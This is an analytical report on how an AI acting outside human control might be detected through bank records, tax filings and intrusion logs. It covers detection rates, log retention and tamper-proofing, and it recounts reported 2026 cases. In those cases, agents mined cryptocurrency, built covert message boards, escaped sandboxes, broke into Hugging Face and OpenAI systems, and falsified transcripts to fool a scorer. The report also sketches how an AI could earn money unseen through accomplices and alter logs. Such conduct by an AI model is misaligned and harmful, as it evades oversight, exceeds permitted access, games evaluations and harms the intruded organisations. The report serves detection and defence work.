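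*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier study by the same economists, examined fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection relied on a wide group that included employees, the media and industry regulators, rather than mainly on investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to gain money. A company run by an AI might have no employees, which would remove some of the people best placed to notice that something was wrong.

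Banks' reports to the government offer another way to measure discovery. In the 2025 fiscal year, 4.8 million suspicious activity reports were filed, or about 13,000 a day. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data that year but does not publish the share of reports that anyone used. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, a median of about 4% of reports led law enforcement to follow up with the bank. That probably understates their use, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank, and the banks had an interest in showing that the system wastes their time.

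In 88.6% of the cases that the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in the 2025 fiscal year, the main suspect was connected to at least one bank or cash report, but only 11.7% of the cases started from such a report. About three-quarters of the cases therefore had a report but started from something else, though banks may have filed some of those reports after the investigation began. Financial records are much more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding a new one. The percentages cover only people the IRS investigated, so they leave out anyone whom a bank reported but the IRS never investigated.

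FinCEN's counts of suspicious activity reports that named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes, including complex financial crime, organised drug crime and international terrorism, add up to about 20,100, or 0.4% of the year's filings. Other agencies also use the reports, so this is not the share that proved useful. Of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime, 38.8% had a link to a suspicious activity or cash report, compared with 15.1% for international terrorism, where the sums may be small and the transactions ordinary.

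Banks sometimes fail to check the payments they record. In October 2024, US authorities penalised TD Bank for failures that included leaving most of its transactions out of automated monitoring. According to the Justice Department, the unmonitored transactions made up 92% of the bank's transaction volume between 2018 and early 2024, or about $18.3 trillion. The bank still had records of those payments, so anyone with a reason to ask could have looked them up.

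The share of criminal money that authorities stop is smaller still, although the best-known estimates are old and rough. In 2011, the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that governments seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered money worldwide. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities provisionally seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. In 2023 it still put the recovered share below 2%. Nobody can measure the totals behind these percentages, but even if the true share were five times as high, about nine-tenths of the money would have got through.

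### Split records, borrowed names and missing owners

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, shows how someone can build a huge position while dealing with several well-informed institutions. It used total return swaps, in which a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to a client, who pays a fee and puts up a deposit. Because the banks appeared as the shareholders, Archegos did not have to file the disclosures required of a direct owner of more than 5% of a company's shares.

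Archegos made similar deals with several banks at once. Each bank could see only its own deals with the firm, and prosecutors later showed that Archegos staff had lied when banks asked about its positions elsewhere. According to the prosecutors, the firm's own capital grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion in roughly a year, and its total positions reached about $160 billion. Its capital doubled about every two and a half months, in part because its own buying pushed up the prices of the shares it held.

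This ended in March 2021, when one of Archegos's largest holdings fell in price and the firm could not meet the banks' demands for more money. The banks discovered the size of the problem as they shared information and sold shares. Together they lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. An AI that traded with less borrowing might never have triggered the crisis that made its counterparties talk to one another.

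Since November 2021, US rules have required dealers to report such swaps to central repositories, so a regulator can in principle add up one client's positions across banks. Banks can also share information directly with each other about suspected money laundering. More than 7,200 institutions had registered to do so by the 2025 fiscal year, but only 1.4% of suspicious activity reports, about 65,500, mentioned this sharing. Law enforcement can instead send a suspect's name to nearly 14,000 institutions and ask which of them have an account in that name. It did this for 6,883 subjects that year and got 64,259 matches. This is a powerful way to connect records held by different institutions, but it works only when investigators already have a name.

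The North Korean government has exploited a different weakness by placing thousands of its citizens in remote technology jobs under other people's identities. They do the work and collect ordinary wages, most of which go to the state. In one case, Christina Chapman of Arizona ran a "laptop farm", a house full of computers that employers had posted to people they believed were their new staff. The workers logged in to these machines from abroad so that they appeared to be in the US. The Justice Department said that the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million over about three years. That is an average of around $55,000 per business, which is unlikely to stand out in a payroll.

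Every organisation in this chain kept proper records. Employers had payroll entries, banks had deposits, and the tax authorities had reports of income, all in the names of real Americans who had not earned the money. An AI could do the same kind of job and would need borrowed names too. A person whose identity is stolen may complain, since they can receive a tax demand for wages they never saw. An accomplice who lent their name for a share of the pay would have no reason to report anything.

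Some of these workers were exposed by their computer activity. In July 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to resist cyberattacks, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person. The company's security software detected the engineer's new laptop loading malware soon after it arrived. If the worker had only done the job, the company would have had much less evidence.

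The records also miss some company owners, because nobody has to name them. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to report their real owners to a Treasury database from January 2024, and the Treasury expected more than 30 million to do so. In March 2025, an interim rule exempted every company formed in the US, with immediate effect. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, but they do not have to name American owners. The Act is still law, so the Treasury could restore the requirement for US companies with another rule.

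This deprives investigators of a single list they could have used to check whether the same person was behind fifty unrelated companies, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. The public could never search the database, and someone fronting for an AI could have lied on the form or truthfully entered their own name. A company that wants a federal tax number still has to name a responsible person, and its bank still has its own file.

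### Theft and ordinary income

Bybit noticed its loss almost at once because it was the victim of a theft, and a victim usually has the motive, the records and the right to demand action. Acting quickly then makes a real difference. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to stop stolen money before it moves on. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it. Partners froze $182.2 million of that, or 50%, and returned $95.5 million. These cases are not typical, because someone reported and referred them, but the share frozen is still far above the 1% or 2% for criminal proceeds in general. Much criminal money comes from drugs and other trades whose customers are unlikely to report them.

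Income that looks lawful has no victim. If an AI held fifty remote jobs at $8,000 a month each, through fifty accomplices, it would take in $4.8 million a year before paying the accomplices. Every payment would appear in at least two banks' records and in a tax return, and every employer would have received the work it paid for. The scheme could go undetected indefinitely, because nothing in the normal course of business would lead anyone to investigate.

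This approach has limits. The AI would need fifty people to keep quiet or remain ignorant, and any one of them might quarrel over money, boast to a friend or receive a letter from the tax office. The $4.8 million is also trivial compared with the resources of a large company or a state, and the obvious ways to grow faster are risky: hiring more accomplices adds witnesses, large trading positions are subject to disclosure rules, and theft leaves victims who might report it. An AI that relied on honest work would therefore be hard to detect while it was small, but it would probably grow slowly unless a few customers would pay enormous sums for its work.

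Such an AI may be easiest to recognise when it spends the money. A small consultancy that spends nearly all its income on renting processors looks stranger than one that pays salaries and rent. Bollinger and colleagues suggest using unusual bills and patterns of buying computing power to complement other monitoring, but add that no single institution currently combines financial records with network and open-source evidence to look for AI loss of control. A bank's crime team looks for laundered money and would have no category for a customer that earned its money legally but was owned by an AI.

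### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME, the agent that turned to mining cryptocurrency during its training, is the closest thing so far to a real case of an AI trying to make money without being asked. According to *Let It Flow*, the firewall alerts that exposed it included some for attempts to probe resources on the internal network and others for traffic that looked like mining. No bank, exchange or accountant helped discover it.

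ROME's mining might have left a financial trail. Miners usually join a pool, a service that combines many machines' work and pays a share of the earnings to each participant's address. A successful agent would have left a series of small payments on a public ledger, but without the network alerts nobody would have had a reason to pick out its address from those of other miners. The developers' account mentions no wallet, coins or payments, so it is unclear whether ROME earned anything.

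It is also unclear what the behaviour shows. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links it to safety researchers' long-standing warnings about instrumental convergence. The developers call the mining and the hidden connection "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while rewarding it for success, and report that the agent's tasks required neither. Yet Bollinger and colleagues, writing three months after the story reached the news, knew of no confirmed loss-of-control incident.

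The mining alone does not establish the alarming explanation, that ROME wanted money for some further purpose. If it did, one would expect some sign of that purpose, such as an attempt to buy server time, but the published account describes none. An agent that had learned from vast amounts of public code might also have run mining software because it had seen many examples of people doing so, with no further plan. The developers' logs could help decide between these explanations, particularly if they recorded the agent's reasoning before it started mining.

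ROME's mining was also closer to theft than to honest income. Mining on rented processors often costs more than it earns, but it becomes attractive when somebody else pays for the machines. Here the developers paid, which gave them a higher bill and a reason to investigate, although the firewall alerted them first.

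## Intrusions: what logs record and how they are lost

An intrusion usually creates far more records than a payment does. A single login can produce entries on several systems within a second. But most of these records belong to the victim, who may keep them for only a few days, and the intruder may be able to access them.

### Following one intrusion

Suppose an AI uses an employee's stolen password to gain access to the employer's computing power. It logs in, moves to a server with wider permissions, starts twenty machines in the company's cloud account and sends some files to an outside storage service.

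A login goes through an identity system, which checks passwords and controls what each account may do. The system records the account, the time, the network address and usually the type of device. Many companies rent this system. Microsoft's version keeps sign-in records for 7 days on its free plan and 30 days on paid ones. Customers can read the records but not edit them.

The server keeps its own log of logins and other activity. On Windows, the security log is limited to 20 megabytes by default. Once it is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so a busy server may hold only a few hours or days of history. Many companies also install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each machine and sends a copy of its records to a central service.

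Firewalls and routers record which addresses connected, when, and often how much data they exchanged. But Jurgen Kutscher (2026), who runs the consulting arm of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, explains in *M-Trends 2026* that these devices have little storage and can't run the usual security software, so investigators may find few traces of an intruder on them.

The cloud provider records the commands that started the twenty machines. Amazon keeps a free history of such commands for 90 days, and Google keeps one for 400 days. The machines will also appear on the company's next bill, where someone in accounts might question them. The storage service that received the files has a record of the upload, but the victim has no automatic right to see it and may not know which service to ask.

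| Record | Who holds it | How long it may last | Could the intruder alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs on a computer or server | The victim | Hours to weeks | Yes, with an administrator's access |
| Copies from endpoint detection software | Often a security company | Often 90 days, or a year for an extra fee | Not copies already sent |
| Sign-ins to a rented identity system | The identity provider | 7 to 30 days | Not past entries |
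| Firewall and router logs | The victim | 1 to 30 days | Yes, if it controls the device |
| Commands to a cloud account | The cloud provider | 90 to 400 days | Not the provider's own copy |
| Uploads and messages to outside services | Other companies | Varies widely | Only by breaking into those companies too |

Companies can keep almost any of these logs longer by paying for storage. *Stopping real-world attacks* (2026), a guide from the British security company Sophos, gives a default retention period of 90 days for the company's monitoring service, extendable to a year.

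### When the intruder controls the log

An intruder who becomes an administrator of a server has the same power over its log as the owner. A single intrusion can therefore provide both computing power and control over the record of who took it. A bank transfer is harder to erase because customers cannot edit their bank's ledger, and removing all trace of the transfer would mean breaking into at least two banks.

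The usual defence is to copy each entry to a separate log server as soon as the machine writes it. An intruder has to break in before it can delete anything, and by then a record of the break-in may have left the machine. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends immediate copying for this reason. The log server then becomes a target too, so it needs its own passwords and administrators.

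Append-only storage goes further. It accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones for a fixed period, even from an administrator. A cheaper method lets people detect changes instead of preventing them. The system attaches a fingerprint to each entry, which is a short code computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing an entry changes its fingerprint and therefore every later one. An intruder who controlled the machine could recompute them all, so somebody else has to hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. Blockchains use the same idea, with many computers holding copies.

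These methods protect a log entry after the machine has written it, but they don't ensure that the entry is accurate. If an AI logs in with an employee's password, even a perfectly secure log will show the employee logging in.

Deleting logs also leaves evidence. When someone clears the security log on a Windows machine, the system writes a new entry recording the deletion, as Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) points out. A log server can raise an alarm when a machine that normally reports every few seconds goes silent. Probably nobody will investigate an hour's silence at a company where machines drop out every week, though it would be alarming at one whose logs are always complete.

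### How often logs are missing

Sophos publishes some of the best figures on missing logs, drawn from the incidents its own teams handle. Logs were missing in 47% of its 413 cases from 2024. They were unavailable in 20% of cases, attackers had cleared them in 17%, and the company had not kept them long enough in 7%. Attackers therefore caused only a little over a third of the losses.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Its list of miscellaneous findings ranks missing logs below a lack of multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone), at 59%, and above unprotected machines, at 29%, which puts their share between those figures. Logs were still missing mainly because they were unavailable, but cases in which they had expired doubled, largely because of firewalls that kept them for only seven days by default,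 or in some cases 24 hours.

About 84% of the organisations in both datasets had fewer than 1,000 employees, and a large cloud company would probably keep better records. Monitoring in advance also seems to help. In 2024, logs were missing in 39% of cases at companies that already paid Sophos to monitor them, compared with 66% at companies without that service. Sophos has a commercial interest in this comparison, and companies that buy monitoring may be more careful in other ways, but monitoring probably does make some difference to whether logs exist.

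Sometimes the supplier decides which customers get a log. In June 2023, the US State Department used a detailed record of mailbox access to discover that Chinese hackers were reading its email. At the time, Microsoft included that record only in its more expensive subscriptions, so victims without one had no such record. After criticism, Microsoft gave more customers access to detailed logs and extended its standard retention from 90 to 180 days.

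Even after a company finds an intruder, missing logs can leave it unable to prove what the attackers took. Mandiant notes that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. If the intruder were an AI, the company would also have to consider whether the AI had left a copy of itself on any machine whose logs were missing.

### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The median across Mandiant's investigations in 2025 was 14 days. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the 2015 median as 146 days, but the long-term decline has stalled recently.

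| Year of investigation | Median dwell time | Victims who first heard from someone outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 days | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 48% |

The last column includes victims who learned of the intrusion from the attackers, usually through a ransom demand. These made up 14% of cases in 2025, while another 34% heard from an outside party such as the police or a security company. The remaining 52% found the evidence themselves, up from 43% in 2024.

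Ransom demands reveal intrusions and so lower the median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected. An AI that wanted to keep its servers would have no reason to send one, so the median is too low to show how long such an AI would go unnoticed. According to Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, the median dwell time in 2024 was 5 days when the attacker announced the intrusion, 10 when the victim's own staff found it and 26 when an outsider did. The last two figures were about 9 and 25 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Mandiant (2024) listed ransomware among the reasons dwell times had fallen.

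Spies and North Korea's remote IT workers are a closer comparison, because they also want to keep their access. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025. In that time, an AI that doubled its resources every 30 days would increase them about 17-fold. The IT workers are especially hard to spot in logs, because their employers issued their accounts and most of their activity was ordinary work for those employers.

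Sophos reports a much shorter median of three days, probably because its customers are smaller, many already pay for monitoring, and ransomware is common among its cases. Even so, detection often came too late to protect the data. When attackers stole files, they typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected it. Mandiant's 2024 figures also suggest that detection often comes too late, since its "red teams", which break into clients' systems with permission to test them, needed only five to seven days on average to achieve their goals.

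The detection lag D from the earlier inequality often exceeded T, the time the intruder needed. A thief needs only one copy of the files, but an AI seeking lasting power would need to keep what it had taken and probably take more, so finding it on day 14 could still be useful.

All these figures come from intrusions that somebody found. SecurityWeek (2024) makes the further point that Mandiant's numbers reflect its own work and are not a complete global picture. If a share u of all intrusions is never found, the share found within the reported median time is

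(1 − u) / 2.

If half of all intrusions go undiscovered, only a quarter are found within 14 days, and the median time to discovery for all intrusions has no finite value. Nobody knows what share of intrusions actually goes undiscovered. No event comparable to Arthur Andersen's collapse has exposed a whole group of networks to extra scrutiny that would allow an estimate. Recent figures also leave out intrusions that began in 2025 and will be discovered only years later.

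### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Two state campaigns show how long skilled intruders can remain hidden, and how small the clue that exposes them can be.

By September 2019, hackers had entered the network of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer systems. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers hid malicious code in Orion updates, which about 18,000 customers installed from March 2020 onwards. They then broke further into the networks of roughly a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

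The Justice Department came close to discovering the campaign in May 2020, when it had evidence of the intrusion but did not recognize it. *Wired* reported in 2023 that department staff had noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion and asked Mandiant for help, but the department, Mandiant and SolarWinds all failed to identify the cause.

FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the intrusion after someone registered a second phone to approve logins to an employee's account. A colleague asked the employee about the phone and learned that it wasn't theirs. (The XZ Utils backdoor was also discovered, in 2024, because one person looked into a small oddity.) Investigators traced the FireEye intrusion to Orion, and the company published its findings in December 2020, almost nine months after the first tainted updates. Other Orion customers could then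 search their own logs for the same signs, but a company that kept logs for only 90 days no longer had any from the spring.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, kept hidden access to some victims for at least five years. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes how the group entered communications, energy, transport and water companies. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

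The group mostly used real accounts and tools already on the machines, so its activity resembled ordinary administration. It also selectively deleted logs, but in one case a firewall's crash log still contained evidence of an attack. Because passwords change, the group had to return for new ones to keep its access. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. Each visit could leave more traces, and the visits helped investigators see how long the group had been there.

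One victim of Volt Typhoon was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The Record reports that the utility learned of the breach when the FBI phoned its assistant general manager on a Friday in November 2023, and agents arrived the following Monday. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the security company Dragos found the group had been inside for 300 days. The FBI and its partners had been tracking Volt Typhoon across many organisations and had publicly described it that May, but the utility could see only its own network.

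As with the Bybit theft, that advantage depends on having a known group to track. If each copy of an AI intruder behaved differently, records from one victim might not help the next victim.

Recent intrusions involving Brickstorm, a program that gives hackers hidden access to network equipment, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's data. With the common 90-day limit on logs, the record of how such an intruder got in would have expired about ten months before anyone looked for it. CISA considers thorough, centrally stored logs necessary for catching intruders who use a system's own tools. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, though a year is still 28 days shorter than the average Brickstorm intrusion.

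### Whether AI helps the reader or the intruder

Logs are wasted mostly because nobody reads them, so AI could make the biggest difference by reading them. In the invented example of a single act, the chance that someone read the record was 20%, and the chance of a useful response was 2.6%. Raising the chance of reading to 80% would raise the chance of a useful response to about 10%. If the relevant logs were also missing 47% of the time, as a pessimistic reading of Sophos's figures would suggest, that chance would fall to about 6%.

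The AI agent in *SIR-Bench* caught more real attacks than human analysts typically do. Such agents can also work all night, which matters because attackers launched 88% of the ransomware in Sophos's latest cases outside the victim's business hours. But neither Sophos nor Mandiant measures how much AI has shortened dwell times. The rise in victims who found intrusions themselves might be partly due to AI, or to better ordinary software and more staff.

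Intruders gained less from AI in 2025 than many people expected. Mandiant found them using it for research, deceptive messages and writing malware, including two programs that queried language models while running to help avoid detection. But it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker among its 661 cases for the year, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. The real number was probably higher, since Sophos says it is nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email.

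In September 2025, Anthropic detected a more serious case, in which a Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The company found the campaign by examining activity on its own service. Because the intruders rented the model, they left additional records in a place they did not control, which an AI running on its own hardware would not do.

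An intruder could also use AI to read logs and get a better idea of what normal activity looks like. Volt Typhoon already studied its victims' security logs and staff habits, and an AI could do this faster and at many more companies. The defender still has the advantage of seeing records from the whole network, including copies the intruder doesn't know about, but only if someone has collected them.

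Speed may help an intruder more than stealth. In Sophos's latest cases, the median attacker took 3.4 hours to target the system that controls a company's accounts and permissions. An AI might do it in minutes, before a person had read the first alert. Sophos suggests that hurried attackers may be easier to detect, which would give automated defences a better chance even as human defenders fell behind.

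AI probably helps defenders more than intruders at companies that keep complete logs where intruders can't reach them. It probably helps intruders more on neglected firewalls and routers, like those where the Brickstorm malware lasted for over a year. The 2025 data can't settle this because they end before July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

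## The AI agent intrusions of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of AI agents gaining unauthorized access to computers. The victim's and developer's logs survive, as does much of the agents' written reasoning, a kind of record that investigators of human intrusions never have. Later that year, outside researchers found traces of similar agents, dating back months, on public websites.

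### Three early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to control their access to the internet. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed for its task. According to OpenAI's technical report, it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and soon the agents had a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, they had also found a way onto the internet through the same server, partly with tips from the board.

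An internal team noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access 46 days before agents got into Hugging Face. *Deviant Machines* recounts that this early evidence led to no adequate response.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert after something checked machines on the research network for openings. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They also identified the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

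A third, more obvious warning came when the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the people leading the incident response did not understand that agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

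OpenAI had the records and people read them, but they had trouble deciding what the evidence meant and what to do about it. In the invented chain of probabilities given earlier, the weakest step was reading the records. The setting probably made the decisions harder, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack things, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working.

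If someone had shut the first message board in May, a later model might never have picked up the habit of improvising ways to communicate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, shows that OpenAI began training this new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier models had left there. The model went on to do most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made the July message board more likely.

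### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Some of the 898 ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. The 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and several guessed that Hugging Face might host material from the test.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return some of its own passwords. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's machines. They then gained administrator-level access to several server clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

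The whole recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, but only two and a half were inside Hugging Face. The company had to correct its own account on this point, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Both periods are much shorter than the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's cases.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a monitoring system in which a language model sorts security alerts from everyday noise. The discovery could have come sooner. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places the failure slightly earlier, in combining the signals, but agrees that nobody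 raised the priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction called *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of this evidence came from a third party's online sandbox, which the agents had taken over and used as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting off the intrusion, and its investigators then matched these with records from their own platform.

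The agents had encoded much of what they sent, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets investigators eventually recovered. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

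A single alert left at the wrong priority could cover thousands of agent actions. The daily totals include about 12,700 actions that Hugging Face recovered from 11 July onwards, before or around the time it cut the agents off. Most were single commands, and many failed, so they were not 12,700 separate attempts to gain something.

### Whose agents were they?

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

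On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC. This was a separate break-in, aimed at OpenAI's own research computers, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, agents took full control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool.

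OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection between their incidents on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

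Attribution therefore took nine days from the first access to Hugging Face's systems, even though OpenAI had records of the agents' activity throughout. ROME's developers could compare two sets of logs within one team, but in this case two companies each held half of the evidence. A routine request to cancel some passwords led them to combine it.

### What the agents thought they were hiding from

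OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

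About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group.

Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. The victim's logs were good evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of why, which seriously limits their use in distinguishing a cheating agent from one that wants power.

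Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that proved a task was complete. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had found the codes in the intended way, so they put great effort into altering the transcripts. At least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified entries, all small in scale. As far as the researchers understood, OpenAI had never built such a check.

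OpenAI says, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the logs, but given the 7%, an investigator still could not trust every line of a transcript.

In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was to trick the scorer, not to deceive people. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which often described the tampering plainly. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to get past human reviewers.

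The researchers acknowledged several limits to their investigation. The data lacked some of the agents' communication, and there was so much text that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the warnings in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also studied only agents that had used the message board, so the 7% figure cannot be generalized to all of OpenAI's agents.

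The researchers' timeline makes the containment look a little less impressive, because the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut access. By the morning of 12 July, a day before the cutoff, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and the attack had produced little of use against the scorer. Activity dropped sharply as a result.

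### Traces that anyone could have read

In early September, four independent researchers revealed that agents had also been communicating on a public wiki. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents on a web research test spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to help one another. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found more sites, and Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) put the number of additional sites at more than ten. This activity did not amount to hacking.

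On 23 September, the non-profit research lab Transluce released tens of thousands of records from urlquery.net, a service that opens a web link on a user's behalf and publishes a report of what happened. Agents with restricted internet access had used it to reach sites they could not open themselves. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this use back to 6 March with fairly high confidence. Weaker evidence goes back to November 2025, and similar activity continued until at least 16 September 2026.

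The records include attempts by AI agents to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None appears to have succeeded. The agents were looking up statistics for tasks unrelated to security, and tried hacking when ordinary requests failed.

A week later, the same team published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), based largely on a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. On 17 June alone, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to get around its filters. When Transluce told the department about this on 25 September, a spokesperson said the department had seen no effect on its services.

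Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, then spent 48 hours examining public data of the same kind. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company counted 55 affected organisations, including the FBI's crime statistics site and the Mayo Clinic. "Affected" is a broad term here. Most of the data was public, and OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that much of the activity was routine research.

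The company's more worrying finding was that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so public evidence could not rule out access to sensitive data (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026). One of its founders thought the agents might have chosen those methods to cover their tracks. The same methods also got them past the limits of their sandbox, which would explain the choice without any intent to hide.

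### How Australia found out

The agents reached the systems of Australian government agencies, among others. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older activity.

OpenAI then waited until 10 September to tell the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on reports in the *Guardian*, says the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read it on 11 September, informed the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the access. Nobody had recognised the access for roughly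 58 of those days, and for the other 38 the information was moving between people who could have acted on it.

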